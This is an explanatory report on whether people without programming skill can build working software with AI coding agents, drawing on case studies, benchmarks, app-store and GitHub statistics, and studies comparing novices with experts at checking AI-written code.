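# Building software with AI without programming skill, and the problem of checking it

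## What does it mean to build software without being able to check it?

Software is a set of instructions for a computer. Programmers write these instructions as source code, in a formal language such as Python or JavaScript, and the computer translates and carries them out. Most people see only the running program, with its buttons, forms and results, and without training in programming they would understand little of the source code. But the source code determines what the program does with every possible input, and someone who runs the program a few times sees only a few of those cases.

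Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now turn a request in ordinary language into working source code. People who cannot program therefore have custom software. It is hard to say whether they can now build what they could not build before, because they can have a program without knowing whether it is correct, and AI has so far made programs much easier to get than to check.

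A small case from Romania shows most of the difficulty. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how a primary-school teacher with no background in software got an application for managing school trips. Her co-author, a computer scientist, had built her applications until then. This time she wrote a detailed description in Romanian, he added four technical requirements, and she gave the result to Google AI Studio, a browser tool in which Google's models build applications. The build took about seven minutes. The two of them then spent more than 24 working hours testing the application. They were writing a paper, and few people would test a school-trips app so thoroughly, but a less patient builder would probably have missed much of what they found.

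### From a request to a running program

A chat assistant returns only text, so the person has to copy the code into another application, run it there and come back with any error message. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026), a guide for medical staff with little or no coding experience, calls this workflow fragmented and points beginners to platforms such as Lovable and Replit, which put the conversation, the code and the running program in one browser window. Either way, the builder describes the simplest useful version, runs the result, reports what is wrong, and asks for the next feature once the last one works.

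A coding agent takes over the inner part of that loop. Willison defines an agent in *What is agentic engineering?* as software that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal, and explains the mechanism in *How coding agents work*. The language model still only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model a list of tools it can call, such as one that executes commands on the computer. When the model's output contains a call, the harness extracts it, executes it and puts the result into the next prompt, and the model continues from there. With a tool that runs code, the agent can write a program, run it, revise it based on the error message and run it again, many times before a person looks at anything. As a result, the program a person finally sees has usually run without crashing, and its remaining faults are more likely to be ones that don't cause a crash.

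People have handed over the writing of code before. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) recalls FORTRAN, the 1950s programming language that replaced large amounts of hand-written machine code with automatic translation and so opened programming to more people. Hardly anyone who used FORTRAN went on to read the machine code, but that is a weak reason to stop reading Python today. A compiler, the program that does the translating, starts from a text with a fixed meaning, while a coding agent starts from a request that leaves things open and has to fill them in. If someone asks for a form to enter school trips, the agent has to settle whether the form accepts past dates, and the person may never learn that there was a decision.

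### Where "vibe coding" comes from

This way of working is commonly called vibe coding. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) traces the name to a post of 2 February 2025 by Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI work at the carmaker Tesla. In the post, which *Vibe Coding* (Fowler, 2026) reprints in full, Karpathy describes talking to the AI by voice, accepting every change without reading it, pasting error messages back without comment, and asking for random changes when a bug will not go away. The point is to "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy judged the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". A year later, he attributed this to the models of the time, which were good enough for demos and explorations but not much more (reproduced in gu-log, *Vibe Coding Turns One*, 2026).

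Coding agents have since improved a great deal. According to Willison's *104 posts tagged "vibe-coding"* (2026), in November 2025 they became reliable enough for software engineers to use every day. Many programmers now let agents write all their code, and people have started calling this "vibe coding" too. Fowler thinks this is a mistake because these programmers review the code and look after its structure, and prefers to call their practice "agentic programming".

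Karpathy chose not to read code he could have read, a choice that people who cannot program don't have. This difference matters when applying research on vibe coding to non-experts. Sarkar and Drosos made the first empirical study of vibe coding, using about eight and a half hours of video. They concluded that the method still requires programming expertise, but for scanning code quickly, giving the AI the right context and knowing when to take over by hand. Everyone in the videos had programming expertise, so the study doesn't show how people without it would manage.

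### Three kinds of builder

"Non-expert" covers people in quite different positions. Some have neither programming skill nor special knowledge to check the output against. Chloe Samaha, a founder interviewed for Michigan Public's *AI-enabled 'vibe coding' lets anyone write software*, had no training in writing software, yet she and her business partner had a working productivity manager online in less than a day. It draws on its users' email, calendars and work messages. A builder without programming skill can see whether such a product answers a question about a calendar, but could use it for months without finding out whether it keeps one customer's email separate from another's.

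A domain expert knows the subject that the program serves, and can often judge its results without reading any code. Ong and colleagues give the example of a calculator for eye clinics, where doctors adjust the gap between injections according to how the patient is doing and have to count the weeks since the last one. The clinician who wanted it had a working tool in under fifteen minutes. It takes two dates and gives the interval in weeks and days, which any doctor can check against a calendar. Somebody also reviewed the code, which most clinicians could not have done. The Romanian teacher is a domain expert too, because she knows what a school trip involves.

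Another case is the programmer working outside their own field. *Vibe coding MenuGen* (Karpathy, April 2025) describes building a web application that turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. Karpathy had little or no experience of web development, the AI wrote all of the code, and he admits that he doesn't really know how the application works. He still caught a serious mistake. The AI had matched payments to customers by email address, so anyone who paid under a different address from the one they signed in with might never get what they had bought. A trial purchase using the same address for both would have gone through. Karpathy knew enough about programs in general to distrust the design, but a complete beginner probably wouldn't have thought to question it.

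### Four things to verify

Verification means finding out whether a program does what it should, including in cases nobody has tried. It covers at least four separate matters, which the school-trips application illustrates.

One question is whether the program does what its owner asked for. Much of the teacher's program did. It had the menus, forms and reports, all in excellent Romanian, and it refused duplicate pupils and classes. But the teacher had asked for a Microsoft Access database and got a web application that only looked like one, and in one table of totals the column headings were shifted one place to the left. Anyone who looks at the right screen can see faults like these.

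Unusual input is harder to check. The description said that pupils must have been born after 2013. The date picker enforced a limit, but when Mancas and Mancas typed a birth date by hand, the application stored whatever they entered, even a date in the future. They also moved a trip to the year 2030, and then to the year 1. The description had no rule against this, because no teacher would think to include one. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), a study of AI-written code for construction safety, calls this kind of fault a "silent failure", in which the code runs without crashing but computes something other than what the user meant, and a casual look does not reveal the error.

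A program should also resist misuse. A school's records hold children's names and dates of birth, so a program that stores them needs access control, which is a set of rules for which users may see or change which data. The testing in Romania covered the database design and whether the functions worked, but not whether an outsider could get at the records. People seldom attack their own programs, so the owner learns almost nothing about security from ordinary use. Fowler considers security perhaps the most serious risk of vibe coding.

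Finally, somebody will want to change the program later. Fowler warns that code written without attention to its structure becomes difficult to modify, even for a language model, and that adding one feature can introduce errors in unrelated parts. Ong and colleagues worry that beginners will feel confident while their code becomes more tangled. The builder discovers the problem months later, when a small request breaks something that used to work.

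### The claim and the counterclaim

Karpathy (2025) writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that programming "is something anyone can do", and that even trained programmers now produce software that nobody would otherwise have written. There is a good argument for this enthusiasm, because much useful software is small and personal, and its results are visible. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) notes that users can easily judge how an application with a graphical interface looks and behaves, even if they would find it hard or slow to make. The person with the problem also tends to understand it better than a developer would. Ong and colleagues describe many needs in hospitals that are too particular to interest a software company, and that clinicians can state precisely but until now could do nothing about.

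By contrast, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) states, "Users cannot trust what they cannot verify." A non-expert checks a program by trying it, which shows how it behaves in the cases they think of. The cases they miss are often those that a trained person would have worried about. Each successful run therefore makes the builder more confident, while the dangerous cases remain untested. Professionals usually address this with a set of small automatic tests of the code, but the same paper observes that these can be ill-suited to people without technical knowledge. On this view, the non-expert has gained a program of unknown quality, and the better it looks, the less reason there seems to be to doubt it. Karpathy himself ended his account of the menu application by calling vibe-coded web apps "not a good idea for anything of actual importance", though he was writing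 about the tools of spring 2025.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Almost everyone would accept the injection calculator, but not a hospital records system checked only by its builder's impression that everything seemed fine. The two sides disagree about how much of the software people want is like the calculator, and whether anything can replace an expert reading the code when it isn't. A separate question is why checking is hard at all when the builder can run the program.

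### What "could not build before" means

People who were not programmers were building software long before AI tools could help them. *The spreadsheet interface* (1990), by Nardi and Miller, already listed tools for doing this, namely spreadsheets, database systems, statistics packages and HyperCard, Apple's kit for making stacks of linked on-screen cards. *End User Software Engineering* (2011), by Rothermel, Shaw, Wiedenbeck and colleagues, reports that most programs were written by people with expertise in something else, such as a teacher who writes a spreadsheet to save time on grading. It cites a projection that in 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and 55 million workers using spreadsheets or databases. The larger figure goes back to *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, by Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers, who meant people who might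 program with such tools and did not count how many actually did.

Concern about people building software they can't check predates AI. In *End-User Software Engineering and Why It Matters*, Burnett asked what end-user programming "empowers—but to do what?", thinking of the expensive errors in people's spreadsheets. No-code platforms later let users assemble applications from ready-made parts, and anyone with money could hire a developer. Given these options, the claim that non-experts "could not build" something before AI can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

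It may mean that they could not have built it *without learning to program*. This was true of the teacher, who had wanted to learn the basics for years but never found the time, and who turned out not to need them.

It may mean that the person could not have built the software as quickly without AI. Tom Blomfield, an investor who can program, told Michigan Public that he had spent about 100 hours on a recipe website that, by his own estimate, might otherwise have taken him a year. The Romanian case offers a firmer comparison, since the computer scientist also built the application himself, in Access, from the same description, in about four hours. Compared with relying on the help she already had, the teacher saved about four hours of his work, minus the time spent on extra testing.

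A third meaning is that the software could not otherwise be built at the price. *An experiment in vibe coding* (Lawson, 2025) describes an application that Lawson made for his wife's travel plans with a $20 subscription and roughly five hours of his own work. He pays a dollar a month to keep its database running. Few people would pay a developer to build that. Clinicians similarly have small projects that no budget covers, and a lower price can determine whether those tools get built.

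The strongest meaning is *not at all*, and the best example comes from an expert. Rick Brewster has worked on Paint.NET, a Windows image editor, for more than twenty years. To make it run on WINE, software that lets Windows programs run on other systems, he needed a replacement for Microsoft's graphics component Direct2D. Claude wrote one, and Willison quotes Brewster as saying that without Claude this "would NEVER have happened". A company with enough engineers could presumably have done the job, so even "not at all" refers only to what one man has time to do. Brewster did catch some errors in the code's design and memory management, but the component has 180,000 lines, and he says he cannot possibly review them.

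## How much more software is being built, and how much of it works and gets used?

The school-trips application took seven minutes to build, did most of what the teacher asked, and had faults that took days to find. One case can't show how typical that is, so researchers have AI models build many applications from written descriptions, and the researchers then test every application in the same way.

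### What an agent makes from a page of description

Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) prepared 100 descriptions of web applications in non-technical language for *Vibe Code Bench* and reported how well 16 models built 50 of them. Some of the applications are for one person, such as a habit tracker. Others are for starting a business, such as a site for finding and reserving parking, or for use inside a company, such as a tool for approving purchases. The model works alone for up to five hours. It has a database, a payment service in test mode and a dummy mail server, and it can open its application in a browser to try it.

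A second AI system then uses the finished application as a person would, by clicking and typing in a browser. It runs 6 to 23 tests per application. A test for a social network might be to create an account, write a post, comment on it and sign out. Under the original rules, an application passed a test if at least 90 percent of the steps succeeded. An application's score was the share of tests it passed, and a model's score was the average across the applications it built. The automatic tester agreed with human reviewers on about 86 percent of steps, slightly less often than the reviewers agreed with each other.

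In March 2026, the best model on Vibe Code Bench scored 61.8 percent. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that by October, nine recent models selected from the public leaderboard scored between 86.17 and 92.39 percent. Since 23 November, an application has had to get every step right to pass a test. This stricter rule lowered scores across the board, although the applications had not changed. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard with 83.52 percent, according to Vals AI, which runs the benchmark (*Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1*, 2026). It took about 41 minutes and $22 per application.

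### From working features to working applications

A score of 92 percent means that the average application passed 92 percent of its tests, not that 92 percent of the applications work. An owner usually wants all the features to work. If an application has 20 features, and each independently has a 92 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them work is 0.92^20, or about 19 percent, so roughly one application in five would have no faults. Even if each feature had a 99 percent chance of working, nearly one application in five would still have at least one fault.

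Real faults are not independent, because an application with a broken login fails almost every test and a very simple one may pass them all. In the March results, the five best models averaged about 56 percent, with nine or ten tests per application. Of their applications, 8.8 percent passed every test and 12.8 percent failed every test. If faults were independent, fewer than 1 percent would have passed every test and almost none would have failed them all. The figure of 19 percent is therefore only an illustration, and the real share at that score is probably higher.

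Catasta (2026), in *ViBench 2.0*, directly measured the share of fully working products for Replit, a platform that beginners use. In the benchmark, models build 17 web products modelled on well-known software through a series of feature requests, 241 in total, which is closer to how people work than a single description. Each build is tested only at the end and must pass all its test plans. The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98 percent of the plans, but produced a fully working product in at most 65 percent of builds. If faults were independent, a 98 percent pass rate over an average of 32 plans per product would give about 52 percent fully working products, so simple multiplication is fairly close at this pass rate.

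Replit sells the kind of software building that this benchmark measures, so its choice of tasks calls for some caution. But a failure rate of one in three is unflattering, so the company probably didn't choose the tasks to advertise its product. The failure rate is also falling quickly. Across three releases of one model family, the share of builds that fully worked on the first attempt rose from 3 to 53 percent on the products Replit has made public.

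Both results come from models that were given good instructions. Vals AI wrote its descriptions so that independent developers could each build an application that passes every test. The descriptions are longer than the usual vibe-coding prompt, and product managers reviewed each one twice. When someone types only three sentences into Replit, the agent has to guess at whatever is missing.

The tests also cover only what a user can see. In the March runs, nearly half of the failed tests in applications that started came from a missing feature, which an owner would probably notice. Wrong data accounted for 1.9 percent, but a tester that checks only the screen will miss wrong data that never appears there. Tran and colleagues did not test security or whether anybody could maintain the code. They found that connections to outside services caused trouble. The best model at the time passed 71 percent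 of tests on self-contained applications, but only 30 percent on those that had to send email and take payments, which most small businesses would want their software to do.

### More apps, packages and repositories

The number of new apps published in Apple's App Store each year fell by 48 percent between 2016 and 2024, according to figures The Information obtained from Sensor Tower. In 2025 it rose by 30 percent, to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026, developers published 235,800 new apps, 84 percent more than a year earlier. TechSpot (2026) reports almost 560,000 for the first half of the year, so developers must have published about 320,000 in the second quarter. At that pace, 2026 will beat the record of 890,000, set in 2016. Developers set that record without AI agents, so AI tools are not the only thing that affects the number of new apps.

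Other counts of new software have also risen. Programmers publish reusable pieces of code, called packages, in public registries. On PyPI, the registry for the Python language, growth in new packages had slowed to 1 percent a year after ChatGPT appeared, then jumped to 23 percent after the first coding agents arrived in February 2025. On the registry for the Rust language, growth rose from 19 to 123 percent. On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, the number of new public repositories, each holding roughly one project, rose by 67 percent in a year. Malo and colleagues, who compiled these figures, do not claim that agents caused the growth. Spam and changes in registry policies could account for some of it, and growth did not speed up on the same date everywhere.

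It is much harder to find out who built all this software. TechSpot attributes the App Store surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience but gives no data, and a store listing doesn't record whether its publisher can program. The individual builders in the news aren't all beginners. *Quelles apps font exploser l'App Store en 2026* (Laurence, 2026) relays the New York Times's example of Marco Pérez, a software engineer who took a week to make an app that turns photographs into digital stamps. It was downloaded 20,000 times. The registries are even less informative about beginners, since someone who can't program has little reason to publish code for programmers to reuse.

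The best hint that newcomers are arriving is the number of GitHub accounts, which grew by 13.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million per quarter in 2023 and 2024. Many of the new accounts probably belong to beginners. But the total includes inactive accounts, and nobody knows how many of the new ones led to a working program.

A project can also accumulate a lot of code long before its software is usable. In autumn 2026 the makers of the Craft suite set out to rebuild twelve well-known products, including Photoshop, Word and Excel, as free software. In twelve days the project grew to 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61 percent of the recorded changes credit an AI. Its roadmaps describe nine of the applications as "alpha", an early test stage, and the other three as not yet at that stage. The makers' median rating for the applications is 50 percent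 ready for real work.

### Where the extra code goes

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to see how much of their extra code became finished software. Its main measure of activity is the commit, a bundle of changes that a developer saves with a short description.

The study pairs each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who never adopted it but was active at the same time of year and had been similarly active over the preceding twelve weeks. Comparing adopters only with themselves before adoption would be misleading, because people tend to pick up new tools when they are about to be busy. The partner's data come from one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the adopter's own year may have been using AI privately, which would have made the tools look less useful than they were. The effect of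 a tool is the difference between the two developers' growth 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

The study also applied its method to two products without AI, to see how much of the measured effect comes from developers being busy rather than from the tool. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, showed no lasting effect. Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed a 23 percent effect, some of which Docker may have caused. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 109 percent, so busyness explains at most a small part of that increase.

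The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools. Autocomplete, the oldest, suggests code as the developer types. Agents that work under the developer's supervision came next, followed by agents that work alone.

| Stage | What it counts | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Lines added or changed | 17.3 times |
| Files | Different files changed | 3.9 times |
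| Commits | Saved bundles of changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | Proposals to merge changes into a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects | Different repositories worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | Packaged versions for users | 1.3 times |

Added together, the estimates show increases of 180 percent in commits, 50 percent in projects and 30 percent in releases. These totals don't describe a typical developer, because they combine different groups of people: the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The figure for releases covers only developers who had released something before. The increase also shrinks from commits to projects to releases within the separate estimates for autocomplete and for supervised agents.

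Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work at each stage. Somebody has to review the code, fit it into the project and decide when it is ready. How much this limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When it is near zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames are useless without extra wheels. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, so more AI-written code can do little to make up for a shortage of human effort.

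In the model, suppose the material arriving at a stage grows by a factor A while human effort there stays the same. The output of that stage then grows by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity and θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the material it receives. The best fit is σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, for which the formula gives a 54 percent rise in files, against a measured 51 percent. Applying the formula to each later stage in turn gives a 9 percent rise in releases, against a measured 10 percent. With these values, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59 percent.

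The fit is impressive, but it uses two adjustable numbers to match five measurements, all from the autocomplete tools of 2022. With the same numbers, the predicted rise in files, commits and pull requests is far too small for supervised agents, presumably because agents also take over some of the later work. The limit can therefore move as the tools improve. Among early adopters of the coding agent Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after a stronger model came out in November 2025. The study's developer data end in March 2026, and models have improved a lot since.

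### More apps, but not more use

The study also found that around 100,000 new apps a month were arriving in Apple's App Store by April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 before agents. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level. Google's Android store had been shrinking, and recovered modestly. For each month's new releases in these three stores, the study added up their use over their first three months, measured by ratings in Apple's store and by downloads in the other two. This total did not rise in any of the stores.

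A growing share of new apps have almost no users. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent on the App Store, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, reports that new releases across the whole App Store doubled in the first half of 2026 while downloads grew by 2 percent.

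The new apps aren't necessarily bad. People have limited time for apps, and they find them through search rankings and recommendations that don't expand when more apps arrive. A good app could easily go unnoticed among 100,000 others. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish the effects of poor quality from those of scarce attention. They also had barely a year of data on apps from the agent era. Still, if AI had let people build many apps that the public badly wanted and couldn't get before, total use should probably have risen somewhat by now.

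### What this implies for newcomers

The developers in this study were not beginners. Each had to have made commits on GitHub at least eleven weeks before adopting the tool, a rule meant to exclude people who opened an account just to try out AI. The study also left out Replit and Lovable because those platforms mainly serve non-developers. Its method could not measure a newcomer's gain, because it expresses each gain as a percentage of the person's previous output, which for a newcomer is zero.

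Supervised agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers, but by only 62 percent among the most active. This is weak evidence that people who had never programmed might gain more than these developers did, because activity is a poor measure of skill. An excellent programmer who seldom publishes anything on GitHub would also be in the least active quarter.

The model, if applied literally, gives the opposite answer. In the model, AI output has no value until a human has reviewed it, so somebody who can't review code would produce nothing. Non-experts can produce software because nothing forces them to review it, and they may pass quickly through the stage that slows professionals down. If so, a newcomer's releases could grow much faster than 30 percent, and the faults that review would have caught would appear later. Release counts can't show whether the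 extra software is worth the extra faults, or how often newcomers succeed compared with trained people.

### The software that nobody counts

Much of what non-experts build is for themselves or a few colleagues, and they never publish it. The injection calculator for eye clinics probably wouldn't appear in an app store or public repository, and it can be worth having without many users. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out software for internal use. If AI helps most with private tools, flat usage in the app stores is weak evidence against the claim that people can now build what they need.

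The best evidence for this reply is a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents let it build the same thing in-house. This practice hardly existed two years earlier.

But a single skipped purchase could be a $10 subscription, and Malo and colleagues point out that the answers don't show how much money was involved, whether the tool worked or whether anyone still uses it. The survey is also weak evidence about non-experts, because an organisation whose own programmers built the replacement with an agent would give the same answer as one where an accountant built it.

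Other figures suggest a smaller change. Among the 13,338 people who answered a question about in-house software in a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, most said they make small scripts or tools for their team, and only 18.6 percent said they were replacing a paid vendor. In the US national accounts, the share of software investment that goes to ready-made packages rose from 46.3 percent in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while the share that firms build for themselves fell slightly. However, the accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so a tool that a nurse made with an agent over a weekend would add nothing to the total. The statistics miss nearly all software built by people without programming skill, so they can't show that it is rare.

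Only individual cases show what such software looks like. *I'm a GP who's built 10 apps* (Blashki, 2025) describes ten working applications that Grant Blashki, a general practitioner and public health researcher in Melbourne, made without writing any code, most of them in two or three days with Replit's agent. One helps patients prepare a checklist before an appointment, another lets doctors send health tips to patients' phones, and a third checks whether a doctor's plan for a patient fits the clinical guidelines. He also made a to-do list that suits how he works and an app that helps people who know nothing about football get through weekend conversations about it.

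Blashki's own apps get more of his screen time than anything he has downloaded, and he has cancelled several subscriptions because he prefers his own versions. He thinks it helps that he is a doctor and not a programmer, since he knows the order in which a doctor asks questions and doesn't have to explain it to anyone. His experience supports the claim that domain experts can now make tools that suit their work and that no company was offering them. But this is one enthusiast's account, from September 2025, and he doesn't say how many patients or colleagues use the apps.

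He also writes that things break "a lot" and that he doesn't fully understand the code. This hardly matters for the to-do list, because he will notice when a task disappears. But if the guideline checker approves a plan it should have flagged, the doctor sees the same result as for a good plan, and would have to know the guideline already to spot the mistake. Blashki doesn't mention testing the checker on cases with known answers.

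## How well do non-experts do with AI compared with trained people?

The fairest comparison would give people with and without training the same task and the same AI, and have someone else check the results. None of the main studies does exactly this with recent tools. The experiments with an independent check used older models, and the largest study of recent tools inferred success from transcripts.

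### Consultants doing data science

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes a trial at Boston Consulting Group in spring 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants to two groups. One group could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model at the time, and had 15 to 20 minutes of training in how to ask it technical questions. The other group had similar training in using Google and websites such as Stack Overflow. Each consultant then got two of three data-science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The main analysis covers the 487 who submitted both tasks. As a benchmark, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

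In the coding task, participants wrote Python code to clean and combine two files about customers and orders, and then pick out five customers. More than 60 percent of them had never coded or knew only the basics. The statistics task included finding the errors in an analysis plan of the kind an AI might write, and the prediction task asked how predictable a series of football matches had been. The researchers chose tasks that ChatGPT alone got wrong, so a consultant who just copied its answer would fail.

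ChatGPT raised the consultants' scores by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. On coding, this narrowed their gap with the data scientists from 63 points to 14, which is small enough to be due to chance. On statistics the gap fell from 32 points to 12. On prediction the consultants remained well behind.

This was a large effect for people with so little experience, but the coding score gives partial credit, since it measures how many of ten necessary steps a person got right. Only five of the 167 consultants who submitted coding work with ChatGPT got the whole task right, and none of the 133 without it did. A program with nine correct steps is of little use to someone who needs the names of five customers if the tenth step puts the wrong names on the list. The researchers also told participants in detail how to clean the data, because they wanted to test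 coding separately from knowing what the code should do, which a person building their own software also has to work out.

The data scientists had no AI, so the trial doesn't show how far consultants with ChatGPT would be behind experts who also had it, but the gap would probably be wider. With ChatGPT, consultants who were already comfortable with code came within 5 points of the data scientists on both coding and statistics, so knowing how to program still helped.

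These scores are out of date, since a current coding agent could probably do the coding task unaided. What the consultants learned is more relevant today. Afterwards, both groups answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as the chance of three heads in three coin tosses and how to filter rows in Python. The ChatGPT group did no better than the other. They had produced work close to an expert's without gaining knowledge they could have used to check it. However, one or two tasks are not much practice, and Wiles and colleagues allow that longer use might teach people more.

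The consultants who had used ChatGPT also became worse at judging what it could do. The researchers asked everyone how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven problems, including four that it could not solve, such as choosing the best move in a game of noughts and crosses. Both groups were too optimistic about those four, but the ChatGPT group put the chance of a correct answer 5 to 10 points higher on each. A few hours of mostly helpful answers had apparently made people trust the tool more where it failed. GPT-4's particular weaknesses no longer matter much, but a non-expert who builds several working programs in a row could easily come to trust AI too much in the same way.

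### Building with the code hidden

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* reports a more recent experiment that is closer to vibe coding. One hundred students in Zurich built small web applications by typing requests to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The platform hid the code, so students who knew more computer science could not benefit from reading it. All the students first tried out a finished sample application, then had to reproduce it or add features to it. A grader scored each feature without knowing whose work it was.

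The average score was 0.45 out of 1, which falls between "below expectations" and "meets expectations" on the grading scale. The time limits were short, and people with a whole afternoon would presumably have done better. But the students could also check their work against a finished application, which most people who build software can't do. In all but 3 of the 300 submissions, they had tried every feature of that application.

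Students who did better on a computer science test tended to build better applications, with a correlation of 0.39 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with writing skill, measured by an essay, was 0.29. After the researchers allowed for general reasoning ability, the link with computer science remained, but the link with writing was too weak to distinguish from chance. More frequent users of language models did slightly worse, so practice with AI doesn't explain the advantage of students with higher computer science scores.

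Training therefore seems to help even when nobody can see the code. The researchers suggest that computer science teaches people to break a problem into parts and describe exactly what a program should do, but they can't show this from correlations. If they are right, a non-expert is at some disadvantage before any checking begins. Every student had taken an introductory computer science course, so the experiment doesn't show how complete beginners would do. Computer science and writing together accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in scores, so people with little training could still do well.

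### Success in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has the largest body of evidence on current tools. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect privacy, a Claude model, not a researcher, read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise and how the session ended.

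Expertise here means understanding the task well, which does not always require knowing how to program. The model rated expertise by how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice the unusual case the script gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

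Under the strictest measure of success, "verified success", the model must judge that the user achieved their goal, and the transcript must contain at least one firm sign of it, such as a commit, passing tests or the user's explicit approval.

In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, and people in other occupations 29 percent. The gap stayed about the same over the seven months. The rates for at least partial success, a looser measure, were 89 and 88 percent. Expertise at the task made a bigger difference. Novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people rated intermediate or higher. For this comparison, Anthropic matched sessions by the type, subject and estimated value of the work, the month, and whether the user worked in software. Most of the gain came between novice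 and intermediate, which suggests working knowledge is nearly as useful as mastery.

Experts also did better than novices when something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing. Novices reached verified success in 4 percent of these sessions, and experts in 15 percent. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of them, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. The sessions are not quite comparable, because experts ran into trouble less often and on harder problems.

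Anthropic concludes that a coding background is becoming less relevant to successful programming, and that people who know their own field well may now be able to do technical work they couldn't do before. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible because it fits what doctors and teachers have built for themselves. Still, the measures need a closer look before anyone takes 34 and 29 percent to mean that non-programmers make software nearly as good as programmers do.

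### When nobody notices the fault

Anthropic could not observe what happened to the software after the session. A session can count as a verified success if the user thanks Claude for a program without noticing that it has a fault. A commit doesn't rule out the fault either, since it only records that somebody saved the code, and passing tests rule out only the faults they cover.

This could make poor checkers look better than they are. In an invented example, two people each get 40 programs that seem finished, but 10 of each person's programs contain a hidden fault. A programmer who notices eight of the faults and gets them fixed ends up with 38 working programs, while a non-expert who does the same for only two ends up with 32. Both believe that all 40 of their programs work, so both can have 40 recorded successes even though the programmer has six more working programs.

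The measure could also undercount non-programmers' successes. Someone who has never heard of commits or automatic tests may get what they wanted and close the window, leaving no firm evidence of success. People in management had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers, and Anthropic suggests that managers may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for. The near-equal rates of partial success also fit this explanation. So the real gap between the groups could be larger or smaller than five points.

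Occupation is also a poor guide to whether someone can program. Anthropic could infer occupation in about 70 percent of sessions, and a biologist who has written code for twenty years would count as outside software. People who choose to use a coding agent are probably also more technical than their colleagues. The success rates by occupation are unadjusted shares of sessions, so if people outside software attempt simpler programs, similar rates don't mean similar ability.

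Two of the three signals used to rate expertise are whether people know what to ask Claude to verify and whether they catch its mistakes. The finding that experts succeed about twice as often as novices therefore partly means that people who can check the work get better results. The same model also rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went badly may have made the user look less competent.

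I would therefore be wrong to treat the study as an answer to the counterclaim.

If anything, its results fit the counterclaim, except that the ability to check need not come from programming. An accountant who can't read the script can still check its output, because she knows what the month-end figures should be. People who knew neither Python nor accounting couldn't check the script or its output, and did much worse.

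People rated as experts may not have looked at everything Claude produced. A typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions by Claude and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts hand over more work at a time, and their knowledge of the subject helps only with the results they look at.

### Gains among experienced programmers

Other evidence suggests that programming experience still matters. Daniotti et al. (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python code and applied it to more than 30 million GitHub commits by about 160,000 developers. They then compared the same American developers' output when they used AI more and when they used it less. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 percent of Python functions in the United States. At that level of use, developers made 3.6 percent more commits than they would have without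 AI.

The gain came from experienced developers, whose commits rose by 6.2 percent. Early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain, even though newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37 percent of their code and the most experienced developers for only 27 percent. Daniotti et al. suggest that experienced people understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes more quickly. This explanation would fit the counterclaim well, but they did not test it, and they counted commits without measuring code quality.

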